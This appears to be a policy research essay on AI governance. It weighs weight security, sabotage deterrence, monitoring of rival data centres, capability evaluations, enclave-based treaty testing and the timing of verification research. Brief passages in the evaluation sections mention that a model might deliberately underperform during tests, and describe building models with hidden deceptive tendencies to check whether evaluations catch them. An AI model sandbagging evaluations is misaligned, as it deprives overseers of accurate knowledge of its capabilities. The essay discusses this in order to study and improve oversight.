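Outsiders can't query models that companies keep for internal use, so they can't distil them, and theft becomes a much more important way to copy them. The eight-month lag may also be a poor guide to how quickly rivals could reproduce a system that speeds up its own developer's research. Level 5 therefore makes most sense for the case Thiergart and colleagues had in mind, a company close to automating AI research. A company that plans to publish its weights within a few months would gain little from it.

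### Can security be too good?

The Threat of Sabotage scenario needs security that stops criminals but not rival states. On RAND's scale, that is roughly level 3.

Barnett and Scher's condition for a stable standoff amounts to

detection time + response time < breakout time

where breakout time is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Suppose a rival needs three months to detect a forbidden project and two to disrupt it, and the project needs eight months to succeed. The rival has time to act. If better security raises the detection time to seven months, the total becomes nine and the threat no longer works.

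Weak security can cause the same failure. If a country could steal a nearly finished model instead of training its own, its breakout time might fall from eight months to four, and a rival that needed five months to respond would be too late. As AI improves, there may also no longer be a right level of security. If criminals gain the hacking skills that only states have today, defences that stop the criminals will also block more spying by states.

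A company might try to protect its model weights from theft without protecting its data centre from sabotage, for example by leaving the power supply exposed. The draft standard leaves room for this, because its building requirements depend partly on whether the owner wants to prevent only theft or also sabotage. But an isolated network would still keep out many foreign spies and make cyberattacks harder. A rival government would then have less warning, and might have to choose between doing nothing and destroying the data centre. Barnett and Scher want responses to escalate in small steps, which would be impossible with only those two options.

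The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for limiting defences to preserve deterrence. It restricted missile defence because a country that could block an attack might no longer fear retaliation. Even the ability to switch to level 5 within six months might lead a rival to attack before the switch.

This argument matters only if the standoff would otherwise have lasted, and Barnett and Scher doubt that it would. To last, it would need clear limits that rival states could monitor. States would also have to be willing to damage expensive foreign facilities in peacetime, and to keep finding new methods of sabotage as old ones stopped working. Even a successful standoff might leave governments free to build unsafe AI for economic reasons, once they no longer feared a military surprise.

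The invented payoffs from earlier show how much this matters. Weight security scored 8 in a race and 4 in each of the other scenarios. With a 20% chance of cooperation, 50% of a race and 30% of regulation, its expected value was 6.0. If one race in five is a sabotage standoff, and strong security would turn the payoff there into −10, the average payoff in a race falls to 4.4 and the expected value to 4.2, below the 4.9 for evaluation. If half of those standoffs would have collapsed anyway, and security is worth its usual 8 in them, the expected value rises to 5.1, again above evaluation. The case against security therefore depends on standoffs being both fairly likely and fairly durable.

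It also applies mainly to levels 4 and 5. Protection against criminals and insiders is useful in every scenario, including the standoff, and some companies may not have even that.

### Watching a rival without its consent

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it needs cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that visual and infrared satellite monitoring could be ready within a year. Infrared images can help show that a site is in use, since constantly running chips may keep it at a similar temperature all day.

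Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Someone with 100,000 chips could divide them among a dozen or more buildings to try to avoid detection. This would make training harder, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers are getting better at spreading it across many small clusters.

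A large data centre can also look like an aluminium smelter, which needs a comparable amount of power and has transmission lines that are visible in public satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers sending inspectors to every smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. A country monitoring unilaterally can't send inspectors, so it would have to combine the images with other evidence.

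*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide AI chips on the seabed. It finds that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100 chips there but would struggle to maintain them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and people would have to do many of the repairs in person.

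Once running, such a site would be hard to detect. Heat disperses in the water, and underwater microphones might pick up a noise without identifying its source. Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure-resistant hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

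Supply-chain accounting estimates how many chips a rival could have. This is possible because one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Even 300,000 would fill three clusters of 100,000. The Institute for Progress recommends a registry of US chip sales, which would help with future sales but would miss chips that China makes for itself.

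Intelligence agencies can look for information that satellites and sales records don't provide, such as a project's purpose and progress. The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to form a joint team that collects information on Chinese AI executives, researchers, regulators and computer systems. The team would warn the government if Chinese AI development became an imminent danger, and it could find smuggled chips. A rival can discover and remove the sources of this information, and stronger security would make new ones harder to obtain.

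In a race, a government can use monitoring to learn how far ahead or behind it is. That could slow the race if the rival turns out to be weaker than feared, or speed it up if the rival is stronger. A government could also use a list of a rival's data centres to choose targets, and Teague and colleagues note that deterrence depends on being able to find a rival's computing capacity. In the sabotage scenario, good monitoring could partly offset better weight security, because it shortens the time needed to detect a project.

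The same work would be valuable if governments reached an agreement in a hurry. The Institute for Progress expects that governments might strike a deal before cooperative verification tools are ready, leaving intelligence agencies to judge whether the other side was complying. Satellites would suit a simple agreement best, because they could help confirm that a known data centre had shut down. It would be almost impossible to check from above whether a data centre that was allowed to keep running was doing banned kinds of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* casts doubt on whether satellites can even distinguish AI data centres from others.

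This kind of monitoring is therefore more likely to stay useful across political futures than its association with rivalry suggests. But much of the important work needs secret sources and expensive satellites, so independent researchers can contribute only to parts of it. They can count chips from public records, study how small a site each sensor can detect, or examine particular hiding places, as Teague's team did.

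### Racing more confidently and hiding more

Critics of weight security can argue that a developer with well-protected models will race harder, because it expects to keep what it gains. The Institute for Progress expects a safer lead to have the opposite effect, because a country that is comfortably ahead can move computing capacity from automated AI research to safety work. Both reactions are plausible, and there is little evidence about which would be more common.

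Better security's effect on negotiations is also uncertain. In the earlier example, suppose the leading country valued an agreement that both sides kept at 6, no agreement at 2, and an agreement that its rival secretly broke at −10. With a 10% chance of undetected cheating, signing was worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4. If better security made the leader confident of staying ahead and raised the value of no agreement to 5, the leader would refuse to sign. But security would also make the agreement harder for thieves to undo. If that raised the value of an agreement that both sides kept to 7, signing would be worth 5.3 and the leader would accept. The country that is behind might also become more interested in an agreement, since it could no longer count on theft to catch up.

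The concern about secrecy seems stronger. Some experts told RAND that a company should let at most a few dozen people access its weights, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. The draft standard also calls for equipment that prevents outsiders from learning about a facility's work through its power lines, but inspectors might want to measure power for that same purpose. They could put their meters inside the building instead, but only with the owner's consent, and the meters would be easier to accommodate if the designers had planned for them.

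A company can restrict copying of a model's weights while letting outside evaluators test what the model can do, since, as RAND notes, most people who use a model never need to read the full weights. Lawmakers can also require disclosure through separate rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers send the government confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Institute for Progress. Funders who worry about secrecy could therefore favour measures that specifically prevent copying, such as limits on outgoing data, over rules that stop staff from talking about their work.

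## Evaluation science: value under regulation and outside it

Evaluation science is useful outside domestic regulation, though people usually associate the two. Researchers build tests for regulators, but they also study what can be concluded from a test result, which a company or a treaty inspector needs to know as much as a regulator does.

### What evaluation science studies

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Reuel and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions that developers use to assess a model's knowledge and understanding. A high score shows that the model can answer the questions, but it's unclear how closely that ability tracks understanding. The model may also have seen the questions in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that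 benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. The model Claude Mythos Preview finished the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would shrink to 21–40%. Selective reporting also distorts results. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. If all 27 had been equally good, and chance typically moved a score by two points, the best would have looked about four points better than it was.

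Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have used the wrong instructions or tools. Reuel and colleagues therefore treat behavioural tests as giving only a lower bound on a model's capacity for harm. Tests can understate a model's ability by a wide margin. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's score as 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

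Evaluators also have to infer from a test how a model will behave in ordinary use, where conditions may differ. They can't test every possible input. Reuel and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, an early language model, could receive about 10^94 different inputs of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

### What three users would do with the same result

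Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 30 of 100 attempts, and a law requires extra safeguards above a success rate of 25%. The regulator can't yet be confident that the model is over the threshold, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 21%. If the observed rate stayed at 30%, the regulator would need about 320 attempts to rule out a true rate of 25%. It would also need to test every company's models in the same way, so that its decision could survive a legal challenge.

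A company in a race would compare the 30% with results for its previous model and its competitors' models. It might delay the release, give defenders early access, or keep the model for its own use. It would probably accept a rougher test if it gave results sooner. It could also train its next model to do better on the same test, since developers often use capability benchmarks to guide their work. Publishing a test during a race can therefore do more harm than good.

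A treaty inspector would first ask whether the tested model was the declared one and whether its developer had made it perform badly on purpose. If the result held up, the inspector might use it to check the treaty's limits. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts training mainly by the amount of compute. An international technical body would test models trained within those limits and could recommend lower limits if the models proved more capable than expected. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable. Other countries might receive a summary of the results but would get access to the model only if its owner agreed.

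### Uses outside domestic regulation

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models before release where no law requires it, under voluntary arrangements with developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites complaints from evaluators that their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Faster methods would help evaluators under almost any government.

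Evaluations could also determine when pacing starts. The Institute for Progress proposes shifting resources away from automated AI research only if that research crosses defined risk thresholds. Current measurements would make that decision difficult because they conflict. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models established a new, higher trend in AI capabilities, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

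A treaty that bans dangerous capabilities would need a similar threshold, because without one politicians could agree on the ban and still have no way to tell whether a model fell under it. A February 2026 expert workshop concluded that enforceable international red lines would require agreed thresholds, along with verification and diplomacy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that none of the prohibitions in the rules it examined defines the capability level that triggers it.

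Governments also use evaluations to measure a rival's progress. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI didn't need the developer's consent, because the model is open-weight and anyone can download and test it. This doesn't work for models that a rival keeps to itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests estimating their capabilities from economic effects, leaks and interviews, but warns that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

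### The UK and US institutes after 2025

The UK and the US both changed the direction of their evaluation institutes in 2025, which makes them a useful test of political robustness. In February the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. He asked it to develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

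The international network in that title used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network and both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names, but much of the measurement work has continued. The two institutes tested models together before release under their old names, and NIST also lists a joint exercise under the new ones. The UK institute still publishes tests of dangerous cyber capabilities, such as its 2026 report on Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Progress, it has also disclosed a cybersecurity incident similar to, but less involved than, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

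CAISI's output in 2026 includes a good deal of general method. It drafted AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmark tests, and took public comments until 31 March, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after deployment. In February, the international network published its own list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluation. CAISI has also agreed to help another US agency evaluate AI systems that the government is considering buying.

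The institutes' purposes changed more than their methods. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, including encouraging AI adoption, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None mentions safety. A researcher who had developed better ways to measure cyber capabilities would have kept both institutes as potential users, while one who had specialised in bias would have lost the UK institute as a potential user.

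Two allied governments are a small sample, and neither closed its institute. Even so, the US case suggests that the invented payoff table's score of 3 for evaluation in a race is too low. If evaluation's use in tracking rivals and helping agencies choose AI systems justified a score of 5, its expected value would rise from 4.9 to 5.9 at the earlier odds of 20%, 50% and 30%, almost matching the 6.0 for weight security.

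### Testing a rival's model under a treaty

A treaty inspector has to test a model without seeing its weights, keep the test questions from its developer, and prove that this is the declared model. MIRI warns that a country might otherwise submit a weaker model for testing. The usual proposal relies on an enclave, the protected environment inside a chip that confidential computing provides:

1. The developer loads the weights into the enclave, and the inspector loads the questions.
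2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the weights and code and signs it with a secret key.
3. The inspector compares this with the fingerprint of the model in everyday use. To link it to a declared training run as well, the inspector can re-run part of the training and compare the resulting weights.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and fingerprints can prove that two models are identical but not that they are similar. A tamper-proof version history might show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes, but such records aren't yet secure enough for rival states to rely on.

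*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check which model is running using less computation. It relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their internal calculations. A verifier can therefore check a few randomly chosen parts of a calculation instead of repeating all of it. These random checks give only approximate assurance that every step was correct. If two servers disagree about the result, a further procedure identifies the correct one in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the model's size. If each step halves the part still in dispute, a model a thousand times larger needs about ten more steps.

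Enclave evaluations have so far been small:

| Year | Model | Test material | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology dataset | Neither side had valuable secrets at stake |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights | Samples from three public benchmarks | Ran without an AI chip, on a compressed copy of the model |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards | Ran on one AI chip, with some code closed to inspection |

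The first test was a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the second. The compressed model in its enclave answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on an ordinary AI chip, so a secure test can understate what a model can do. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the AI chip.

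Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, ran the 2026 test with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an independent evaluator. They used an enclave on an AI chip, which they say slows computation by less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. But the evaluator had to accept some code it could not fully inspect, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence about what was running. A cautious customer might accept that arrangement, but a rival state could not rely on evidence vouched for by the party it was inspecting.

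*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a way to prove a model's identity would take one to four years to develop, and says it is unclear whether current chips can resist a determined state. If they can't, a secure system could take several years longer. In the meantime, inspectors could watch the tests in person, but they might learn the developer's secrets. Even a perfect enclave would not stop a country from submitting its declared model while secretly using a better one.

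The report describes these security problems as narrower than the problem of making evaluations effective. A developer, or the model itself, might hold back during a test, and for sufficiently advanced models it may be impossible to prove that neither did. Domestic regulators face this problem too, but they can punish a company that lies to them. They can also use proofs of a model's identity. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a proof to show a court that the audited model was driving.

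### How quickly tests wear out

A test that would stay useful across political futures can still lose its value as AI improves. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software. A test is most informative when some models pass and others fail, so one that almost every model fails in March can be close to losing its value by the end of the year.

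Errors in the benchmark itself can have the same effect. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems that developers long used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

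METR's tests have reached the limit of what they can measure reliably. They estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Institute for Progress cites a doubling time of about seven months for the horizon. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of just over four months for a stricter version of the measure. To keep the tests useful for one more year, METR would need tasks of up to about 52 hours at the slower rate or 116 at the faster, and it would have to find out how long skilled people take to do them.

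The invented payoffs show why this is separate from politics. Evaluation averaged 5.33 across the three scenarios. If its payoffs assume three years of use but the tests remain informative for only one, each payoff falls by two thirds and the average drops to 1.78, well below the 4 for verification. Evaluation would be as robust to politics as before, in the sense that its payoffs keep the same proportions, but it would be a poor investment.

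### Which evaluation research lasts

Research on how to build and check tests should stay useful longer than most individual tests. Statistical methods for small samples apply to any set of tasks. Enclaves and procedures for keeping questions secret can be reused with new questions. They would have reduced the leakage from SWE-bench Verified, but would not have stopped scores on ARC-AGI-3 from rising. Studies that compare test results with what happens after release would help evaluators choose better tests.

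Another durable line of research checks whether evaluations detect what they are meant to detect. Researchers can build a known property into a small model, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, and see whether an evaluation finds it. Reuel and colleagues call such models "model organisms". Repeating this with many models gives an estimate of how often the evaluation misses the property. The estimate may not hold for abilities that only the most capable models have, so researchers would have to keep checking it as models improve. Research on elicitation, or how to bring out a model's full ability, is probably less durable. The question will remain, but a given prompting technique may work on only one generation of models.

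Suppose a new benchmark would produce a benefit of 6 for one year, while a better method would produce 2 a year for eight years, or 16 in total. If nobody wants either until a treaty takes effect four years from now, the benchmark is worth nothing and the method is still worth 8.

Short-lived tests can still be worth funding. A timely result can give defenders a few months to repair their systems, and methods achieve little unless somebody applies them to current models. Funders should judge a short-lived test by the decisions it could influence in the next year or so. Researchers preparing for a political future they can't predict have more reason to work on methods than on these tests.

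### When a weak test makes a release look safe

Critics of evaluation worry that weak tests legitimise the release of dangerous models. A company can publish a passing result and invite people to treat it as proof of safety. Grollier and colleagues, cited by Schnabl and colleagues, show that audits can enable "fairwashing", in which an organisation makes an unfair system look fair. Enclaves could make this worse, because a cryptographic signature proves that a test ran as declared but not that the test was good.

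Publishing error rates makes a clean result harder to exaggerate. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A test raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models and misses 80% of dangerous ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

The company could say that the model had passed, but the result would hardly have changed the estimated risk. If the test missed only 10% of dangerous models, the estimated risk would fall to about 4%. Anyone can do this calculation and tell the two tests apart, but only if they know the miss rate.

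This reply depends on the quality of the published figures. For the most capable models, researchers may not know the miss rate even roughly, and journalists or politicians may repeat a result without mentioning its limits. The AI Security Institute stated that its simulated network had no defenders, which at least lets a careful reader object when someone overstates the result.

The damage a weak test can do also depends on politics. In a race, a company would often release its model with or without a clean result, so a weak test may do little extra damage. Under regulation, a clean result might allow a release that the law would otherwise block. Weak tests are therefore most dangerous in the scenario where people expect evaluation to be most useful. Because tests can show that a model has an ability more convincingly than that it lacks one, regulators can rely on test results more when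 imposing restrictions than when lifting them.

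## Option value: when to build before there is demand

Option value is the worth of being able to take an action later, whether or not anyone ever takes it. Unlike a robust tool, an option can be worth building even if it is useless in most political futures.

Suppose a verification tool takes 2 units of effort to build. In nine futures out of ten nobody wants it, but in the tenth it produces a benefit of 100, measured in the same units, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. An evaluation method that takes the same effort and produces a benefit of 6 in every future has an expected value of 6 − 2 = 4. The verification tool is worth twice as much on average, although the evaluation method is far more robust.

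The owner of an option also has no obligation to use it. If using the verification tool would do damage in some futures, its owner can leave it unused in those futures and lose only the 2 it cost.

### Waiting to invest and paying to be ready

Economists developed the idea of option value for decisions that are hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Suppose flooding a valley for a dam would bring a benefit of 10. Preserving the valley has a 40% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, for an average of 8. An owner who has to decide today should flood it. An owner who can wait until the value of preservation is clear will preserve the valley in 40% of cases and flood it in the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. That is 4 more than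 the benefit of flooding today, so the chance to learn before deciding is worth 4.

Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, apply similar reasoning to companies. Under the orthodox rule, a company should invest whenever the expected returns exceed the cost. But a company that can wait may know more next year, and it gives up that advantage when it spends the money today. The expected returns have to cover this loss as well as the cost.

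These two approaches can put different figures on the same delay, as *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows. If a year's delay costs the owner of the valley 1, Arrow and Fisher's measure, the benefit of learning, is still 4. Dixit and Pindyck's investor cares about the overall gain from waiting, which is 3. Both figures depend on the owner learning something. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

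In these classic cases, doing nothing keeps the option open, because the valley stays as it is until somebody floods it. Governance research usually has to create the option, and waiting can mean losing the chance to create it. A government that wants to inspect a rival's data centres in three years may be unable to do so unless somebody starts building the equipment now. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, makes the general point that delay sometimes reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes eliminates the opportunity altogether.

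However, money spent on research can't be recovered, so a funder still gains from learning whether a project will work before spending the whole budget. Suppose a tool costs 20, has an even chance of proving unworkable, and is worth 50 if it works. If the funder commits everything at the start, the expected value is 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5. If the first year's work costs 4 of the 20 and shows whether the design is sound, the funder can stop there when it isn't. The expected value rises to 0.5 × (50 − 16) − 4 = 13, and the project finishes no later than before.

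### The argument for building early

The case for building a governance tool before anyone asks for it has five premises:

- A policy window may open, meaning a limited period in which decision-makers are willing and able to adopt the tool.
- Building the tool and earning people's trust in it takes longer than the window lasts.
- Once the window is open, extra money and staff cannot shorten the work enough.
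- A tool that is finished early will still function when the window opens.
- The tool does no serious harm in the meantime.

The "Off Switch", the means to halt frontier AI development on demand, is the most ambitious application of this argument. Barnett and Scher accept that people disagree about whether to halt, but think it should be uncontroversial that humanity should be able to. They add that the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability, which gives people who doubt that AI will escape human control a reason to want it too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the measures in its draft treaty must be ready when world leaders mobilise.

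The Institute for Progress reaches a similar conclusion, though it does not want a halt. It argues that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need to conduct large-scale inspections or close data centres. Without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. The Institute also worries that visible harm from automated AI research would push politicians into rushed, crude measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

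The tool's benefit differs between the two arguments. For MIRI, it may determine whether a halt is possible at all, while for the Institute for Progress it mainly determines whether an agreement can be narrow. In the second case, if a crude agreement would be worth 60 and a narrow one 100, the tool adds only 40, because governments could have reached the crude agreement without it.

Nobody knows when governments might be ready to act. The Institute for Progress cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at around 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If governments acted only once one of these forecasts came true, a three-year project that began in January 2027 would finish too late for 2028 and about two years early for 2032.

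### A worked example of timing

Suppose each year starts with a 20% chance that a window opens for one year, and that only the first window matters. A verification tool takes three years to build at normal speed, or 18 months as a crash effort.

A funder who waits for the window always fails, because 18 months is longer than a year. If a team starts now, the tool will be ready in time as long as no window opens in the first three years. The chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. Starting a year later reduces it to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

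Starting now also helps if the window opens while the team is still working. Suppose a crash effort doubles the speed of the remaining work. If the window opens at the start of the third year, the team has one year of normal work left and finishes it in six months, halfway through the window. This case adds 0.8² × 0.2, or about 13 percentage points, for a total of 64%.

If the window lasts two years, waiting also works, because a crash effort that begins when the window opens always delivers the tool within it, after 18 months. Starting early then only makes the tool available sooner. A team that starts now and speeds up when necessary delivers about six months after the window opens on average, and in 51% of cases has the tool ready on the first day. Gaining about a year may matter a great deal if AI is improving quickly, but it matters much less than having the tool at all.

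The main comparison is therefore between how long the window lasts and how long a crash effort takes. The example also assumes that a window eventually opens. If there is an even chance that none ever does, all the probabilities of success fall by half.

### Finished tools decay

A tool that nobody uses can stop working. Suppose technical change has a 25% chance each year of making the finished tool useless, and nobody maintains it. The chance of having a working tool when the window opens falls from 51% to

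0.8³ × 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 26%

because with each further year of waiting, both the window has to stay shut (0.8) and the tool has to survive (0.75).

Perfect maintenance would restore the 51%. If a working tool is worth 100 when the window opens, maintenance adds about 26, so a funder who pays for a prototype and then disbands the team gets only about half of the option's value. The team would have to maintain the tool for about two years on average, counting cases in which the window opens before the tool is finished as zero years. Maintenance is therefore worth paying up to about 12.5 a year for, which could easily be a large part of the original annual budget.

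Verification tools can become less useful over time. Attackers look for weaknesses, so the Institute for Progress expects developers to refine their safeguards continually. Data centres replace their chips, and a device that fits one generation may not fit the next.

Changes in AI itself can also undermine a tool, even if it still works as designed. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little below its estimate of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP would produce the capability that once required 10^24, and a detector that could only find the larger runs would miss it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that new chip suppliers could also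 make robust monitoring impossible, and that they become more likely the longer an agreement takes.

This is partly a reason to start sooner, since an early agreement would be easier to check. But it is also a reason not to stockpile finished devices, because inspectors' experience and an understanding of how operators cheat will probably stay useful longer than equipment built for a particular chip.

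### When the tool does harm on the shelf

The owner of an ordinary option can choose not to use it, but researchers have less control over whether others use their published designs. A government could use designs for chip monitoring to watch its critics.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposals create some routes to authoritarian rule, but considers the present course riskier. Ammann and Dalrymple are more optimistic in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, arguing that verification built into hardware would free governments from choosing between no oversight and intrusive surveillance. That may be true of a tool designed to reveal very little, but a government could still demand one that reveals more.

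Even an unlikely harm can change the decision. In the example with decay, a tool that costs 20 and is worth 100 if it works has an expected value of about 26 − 20 = 6. A 10% chance of misuse that does harm worth 60 would reduce that to about zero.

Preparation could also delay an agreement. Some people already think the US should make a deal with China only once elaborate technical checks exist. If engineers promise a much better device next year, negotiators who want to postpone a simple deal can use that promise as a new excuse.

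### Wildeford's case for leaving most of the work until later

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that a lot of verification research is premature. He mainly disputes the premise that nobody can speed up the work enough once there is political demand for it.

Wildeford expects the turning point to look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis than the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crisis lasted thirteen days, and about fifteen people made the key decisions. The treaty took three years to negotiate and another two to come into force. In Wildeford's sketch, a US president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls an emergency meeting. A "scramble" of two to four weeks leads to an interim deal, which buys about three months by keeping AI development short of the point where AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Governments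 use those months to prepare a durable agreement.

During the scramble, officials would not have time to learn to trust complicated new devices, so they would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors, and concentrate on the few data centres capable of the most dangerous training. Rival governments would accept rough and invasive checks they would refuse in calmer times.

Resources would then grow enormously. Wildeford thinks fewer than 100 full-time staff now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and that a hundredfold to thousandfold increase would not be surprising. For comparison, he notes that the US government provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. The newcomers would include people with decades of experience in arms control and in defending against state hackers, and advanced AI systems might do some of the research.

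A hundred people working for three years put in 300 person-years, which ten thousand people could match in eleven days. If labour were all that mattered, three years of early work would bring the finished tool forward by less than two weeks.

Wildeford therefore sorts research by whether governments need it before or during the scramble. He would mostly wait until the interim deal is in place to work on elaborate chip mechanisms, cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, and designs for mutual verification. He wants more work now on inspection protocols, satellite and heat monitoring, accounting for where chips have gone, and attestation (a chip's signed record of the software it is running). He also wants people to work out what the US and China would each do if talks failed, and to draft the memo for the emergency meeting. Philanthropists could offer prizes for tools that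 are nearly ready.

This still supports developing options early, but cheaper and simpler ones. MIRI's draft treaty similarly would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and member countries would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to reduce the number of inspections. In the meantime, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

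Readers of Wildeford's essay disagreed about how much preparation it called for. One reader could think of only a couple of weeks of work, since intelligence agencies already exist. Another thought the hard part was getting someone in power to call the meeting. A sympathetic reader suggested choosing limits that are easy to check. For example, inspectors could look between the racks and confirm that a data centre lacks the fast network cables a large training run needs. An operator could still use the chips for research on algorithms, but the limit would allow time to develop better checks.

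### Work that money cannot hurry

The main weakness in the arithmetic is that some work takes a fixed amount of time however many people join in. If extra people cannot shorten a fraction f of the original schedule T, and r times as many people work on the rest, the new schedule is

T × (f + (1 − f) ÷ r)

A three-year project with a hundredfold increase in staff would take about four months if f is 10% and about 18 months if f is 50%. To finish within Wildeford's three-month interim deal, f would have to be 7% or less. A thousandfold increase in staff raises that limit only to 8%. Whether early research on a tool matters therefore depends much more on f than on how many staff governments eventually fund.

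Chip design probably has a high f. By one estimate, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, changing the chip itself takes more than two years. Some changes to the surrounding circuit board take a few months, and changes to the built-in software realistically take one or two months. Even if Nvidia had agreed in 2026 to add a well-understood verification feature, the first chips with it would not have shipped until 2028, and millions of older chips would still be in use.

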